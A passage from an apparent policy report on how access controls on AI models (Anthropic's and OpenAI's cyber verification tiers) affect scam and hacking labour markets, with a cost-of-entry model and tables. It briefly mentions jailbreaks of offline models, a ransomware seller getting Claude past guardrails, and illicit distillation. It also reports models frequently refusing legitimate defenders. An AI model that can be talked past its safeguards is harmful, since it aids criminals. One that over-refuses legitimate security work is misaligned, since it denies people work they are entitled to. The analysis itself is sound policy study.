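The strictest controls apply to advanced hacking help. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, and users have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, describes three levels of access to Mythos and to recent versions of the company's Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels.

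| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Investigating attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Decision in about two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations | Authorized test break-ins, writing attack code | 75 users; two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations | Authorized tests of power grids and similar systems | 25 users; review with the US government |
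| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organizations | Much the same as Anthropic's Defense level | Fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced authorized testing and research | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

The lowest level of access is fairly easy to get, since a person with a paid Claude account and a valid ID can apply as an individual. But Anthropic keeps records of what approved users do and bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks at every level. A criminal who applied would get better help but would be much more likely to get caught.

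OpenAI introduced the two Daybreak levels in August 2026, arguing in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders should have strong models before attackers use similar ones on a large scale. Days earlier, it had delayed its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company announced limits on the model's advanced hacking features.

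The best evidence that such restrictions work comes from Anthropic. Between December 2025 and August 2026, it found hackers misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. It also describes a group of experienced Russian-speaking thieves who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.

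The clean record covers a short time, however. In early June 2026 Anthropic was still testing its most capable model before releasing it more widely, so the public had Fable for less than three months of the period. Misuse can also take months to discover, and Anthropic can report only what it finds. Criminals may have had little reason to try Fable yet, because they were succeeding with ordinary models. The French-speaking hacktivist and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates broke into organizations without it.

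### What controls do to the cost of entry

A control cannot raise a newcomer's costs above those of the cheapest alternative. Let c₀ be the cost of tools and learning without AI, c₁ the cost with the best AI model and no controls, k the extra cost of dealing with controls, and c₂ the cost of using a weaker model that has none. The newcomer pays

c = the smallest of c₀, c₁ + k and c₂

At most, limits on access to AI models return newcomers to where they were before AI, so they have little effect on people whom AI barely helped.

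In the earlier example, a newcomer takes in $400, bears a risk of punishment valued at $100 and gives up $200 in legal pay, so they enter if c is below $100. The table applies this threshold to four invented newcomers.

| Newcomer | Without AI (c₀) | Best model plus controls (c₁ + k) | Weaker model (c₂) | Pays | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster who needs translation and chat | $150 | 60 + 60 = $120 | $65 | $65 | Enters |
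| Beginner who needs advanced hacking help | $1,000 | 60 + 200 = $260 | $400 | $260 | Stays out |
| Member of a ten-person hacking group | $1,000 | 60 + 20 = $80 | $400 | $80 | Enters |
| Beginner who wants to knock a gamer offline | $40 | 60 + 200 = $260 | $400 | $40 | Enters |

Without controls, the lone beginner in the second row would pay $60 and enter. The group in the third row enters despite the controls because its members split the $200 that the beginner would have to pay alone. Controls therefore favor organized groups over newcomers. The last row shows a customer of a booter service, who never needed AI.

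The evidence fits this fairly well for fraud. Every insider who was asked about AI was using ChatGPT, and one of the compound programs already includes three other translation services.

The evidence on hacking is mixed. Beginners on forums complained about guardrails. But the British ransomware seller, who apparently could not program, still got Claude to write the encryption in 2025, so the guardrails of the time failed to stop the kind of person they should stop most easily. The newer blocks might have stopped him, but nobody has tested this by comparing beginners who use Fable with beginners who use Mythos.

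The effect of controls also depends on whether a request looks harmful, which a simple comparison of fraud and hacking leaves out. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams because those scammers threaten people and demand money. Forum users in 2026 mostly gave Claude ordinary website and administrative work, which gives a filter no grounds for blocking it. Controls therefore most hinder beginners who have to ask for the attack itself.

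### Open-weight models as a floor

Open-weight models limit what access restrictions can achieve, because a person who has downloaded one needs no account and leaves no records with its developer. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a new closed model therefore delays criminals' access to similar abilities by months, and c₂ in the formula keeps falling, unless developers stop publishing strong open-weight models.

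Criminals use open-weight models, but how often is unknown. The apparent developers of one criminal chatbot told a forum that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021. Forum users think DeepSeek's models have weaker safeguards than American ones. Hughes and colleagues also saw users share jailbreaks for models that run offline. These jailbreaks keep working because developers can't update a model on a user's computer. But users found the offline models slower and much less useful, and running them takes expensive hardware.

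Compound managers fear Chinese surveillance, which is a reason to avoid a Chinese company's website or app, but a Chinese model running on the compound's own computers sends nothing to China. If American companies became much better at finding scammers, managers would have a good reason to learn the difference between using a Chinese company's service and running its model themselves.

Open-weight models are probably already good enough for fraud. The agent that won more trust than university staff used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Open-weight models only months behind the best models of late 2026 should hold a conversation at least as well. For hacking, a lag of a few months can matter a great deal, because a stronger model may find a flaw that a weaker one misses.

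Criminals and rivals could also shorten the delay by copying restricted models. Anthropic reported only one case of misuse involving Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's answers. If such a copy were released as an open-weight model, Anthropic's controls would not apply to it.

### The cost to honest users

The countries that supply scam workers also have millions of ordinary people who use AI for school or work. Myanmar and Cambodia together have roughly 70 million people, so even if all of the estimated 300,000 scam workers were there, they would make up less than half a percent of the population. Blocking AI access in both countries would mostly hurt people who have nothing to do with scams, and it would have little effect on compound workers who already use VPNs.

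Limiting access to AI models could even push a few people toward crime. A $5 subscription can help someone in Phnom Penh or Lagos write to foreign clients or learn to program. Without it, that person may earn less from legal work (w in the entry condition).

Identity checks are fairer than blocking whole countries because they apply to individuals. But they exclude people whose only ID is digital or a temporary paper, and poor migrants are more likely to be among them than managers of scam compounds. Requiring checks only for advanced hacking help affects far fewer people.

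Vetting makes it harder to enter security work legally. Axios reports that the leading models frequently refuse requests from many defenders. A small testing firm without better-known credentials can get Anthropic's Red Team level only if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Students and freelancers cannot apply for that level. A young person in Nigeria or Romania who wants to learn attack techniques for a legal career therefore faces some of the same obstacles as a young criminal. The Defense level helps because individuals can get it, but it leaves out the offensive skills that testing firms hire for.

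### Accounts, payments and internet connections

Besides any AI model it uses, a scam operation needs accounts on messaging platforms, an internet connection and a way to move the money. Restrictions on these things work whether the scammer uses ChatGPT, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

A rough calculation suggests that social media accounts can be a much larger expense than AI. If an account costs $85 and lasts for 50 conversations before the platform closes it, that is $1.70 per conversation, compared with about 8 cents for having Claude Haiku write the messages. Closing accounts twice as quickly would add another $1.70 per conversation. Haiku would have to become more than 20 times as expensive to add as much. The 50 conversations are a guess, but accounts would remain the larger expense even if each lasted for 500.

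Closing accounts also has limits. Phone farms get around some of the platforms' checks, and platforms shut out honest people by mistake. Still, platforms can see things an AI company cannot, such as one device opening dozens of profiles or many strangers blocking the same person.

AI also does little to relieve the shortage of money mules. Gressel and colleagues recommend disrupting the operations' financial flows. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, unlike AI companies, can stop a payment before the victim loses the money.

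Cutting a compound's internet connection stops everyone inside from working, from chat workers to closers. The satellite connections at new compounds in Myanmar are a realistic target. But a provider that switched off service to a whole district would also cut off its other customers, and operators can move or find another provider. Captives might also lose a way to call for help.

### How much to expect from limits on AI

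Limits on AI models have a great advantage over policing because a handful of companies can apply them worldwide without the cooperation of corrupt local governments. A beginner in a country with lenient police gets the same refusal as one in London. The companies also have records that could help police find offenders who would otherwise leave few traces. These are good reasons to keep strict controls for advanced hacking, where the best models are more capable than any a beginner can download.

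Relying on limits on access to AI models to shrink the workforce would be a mistake. Most people in this labor market work in fraud, and the operators who control many of them can use weaker models or spread the cost of access over hundreds of workers. The public also depends on AI companies to report how well their own controls work, and those companies want to sell access to as many customers as possible.

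Even successful controls mostly delay access until open-weight models catch up. In hacking, defenders can use the intervening months to find and fix flaws before beginners get the tools to exploit them. Fraud victims get no comparable benefit from a delay, because fraud relies on people's willingness to trust strangers, which software updates can't change.
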